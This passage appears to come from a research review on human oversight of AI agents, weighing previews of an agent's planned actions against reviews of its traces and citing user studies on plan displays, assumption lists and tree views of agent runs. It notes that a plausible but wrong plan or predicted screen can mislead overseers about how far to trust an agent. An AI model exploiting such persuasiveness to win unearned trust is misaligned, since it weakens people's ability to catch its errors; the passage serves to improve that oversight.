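The analogy is strongest for how a plausible account persuades people, because that doesn't depend on whether the account describes the past or the future. Some direct evidence comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), in which 248 people saw an agent's plans before it carried out everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. A plausible plan could easily lead them to misjudge how far to trust the agent. A convincing but wrong screen predicted by a world model could do the same.

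Lists of assumptions also carry over well from reviews to previews. An agent that wrongly assumes a family lives outside Washington will get the price wrong whether it is predicting or reporting it. In the second browser-agent study, participants praised the list of assumptions because it pointed to other choices the agent could have made. Showing the list beside a preview would let the overseer correct an assumption before the agent acts on it.

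The narrowed attention in Tang's study is a reason to be wary of previews that show a single path, and it may also be a reason to show several. One of Tang's participants asked the agent to offer its top three choices. *Atlas*, which displays an agent's run as a tree, gives some support for showing several paths. In its study, 14 people reviewed long research runs with the tree and with an ordinary chat log. Both included the directions the agent had postponed or ruled out, about 28 per run, but people struggled to find them in the log. All 14 preferred the tree for understanding the agent's decisions, and their median workload score was 8.8 out of 20 with the tree, compared with 12.0 with the log. Eight treated the rejected directions as ideas they could return to. The study didn't measure whether they judged the agent's work more accurately with the tree.

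The analogy is weakest for checking. Reviewers of the aquarium answer could visit the aquarium's website, and the programmers could run the code. Someone reading a forecast of a train strike can check the agent's sources but not the outcome, so errors in previews may be harder to catch than these studies suggest. Traces also usually describe one course of action, so most of these experiments don't test how well people compare several.

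One advantage of previews is that the agent's next action often shows whether the forecast was right. An interface could show the overseer the predicted and actual results together, much as Dissanayake's participants saw their results between rounds. That might teach her which forecasts to doubt, but she could only check the forecast for the option she chose.
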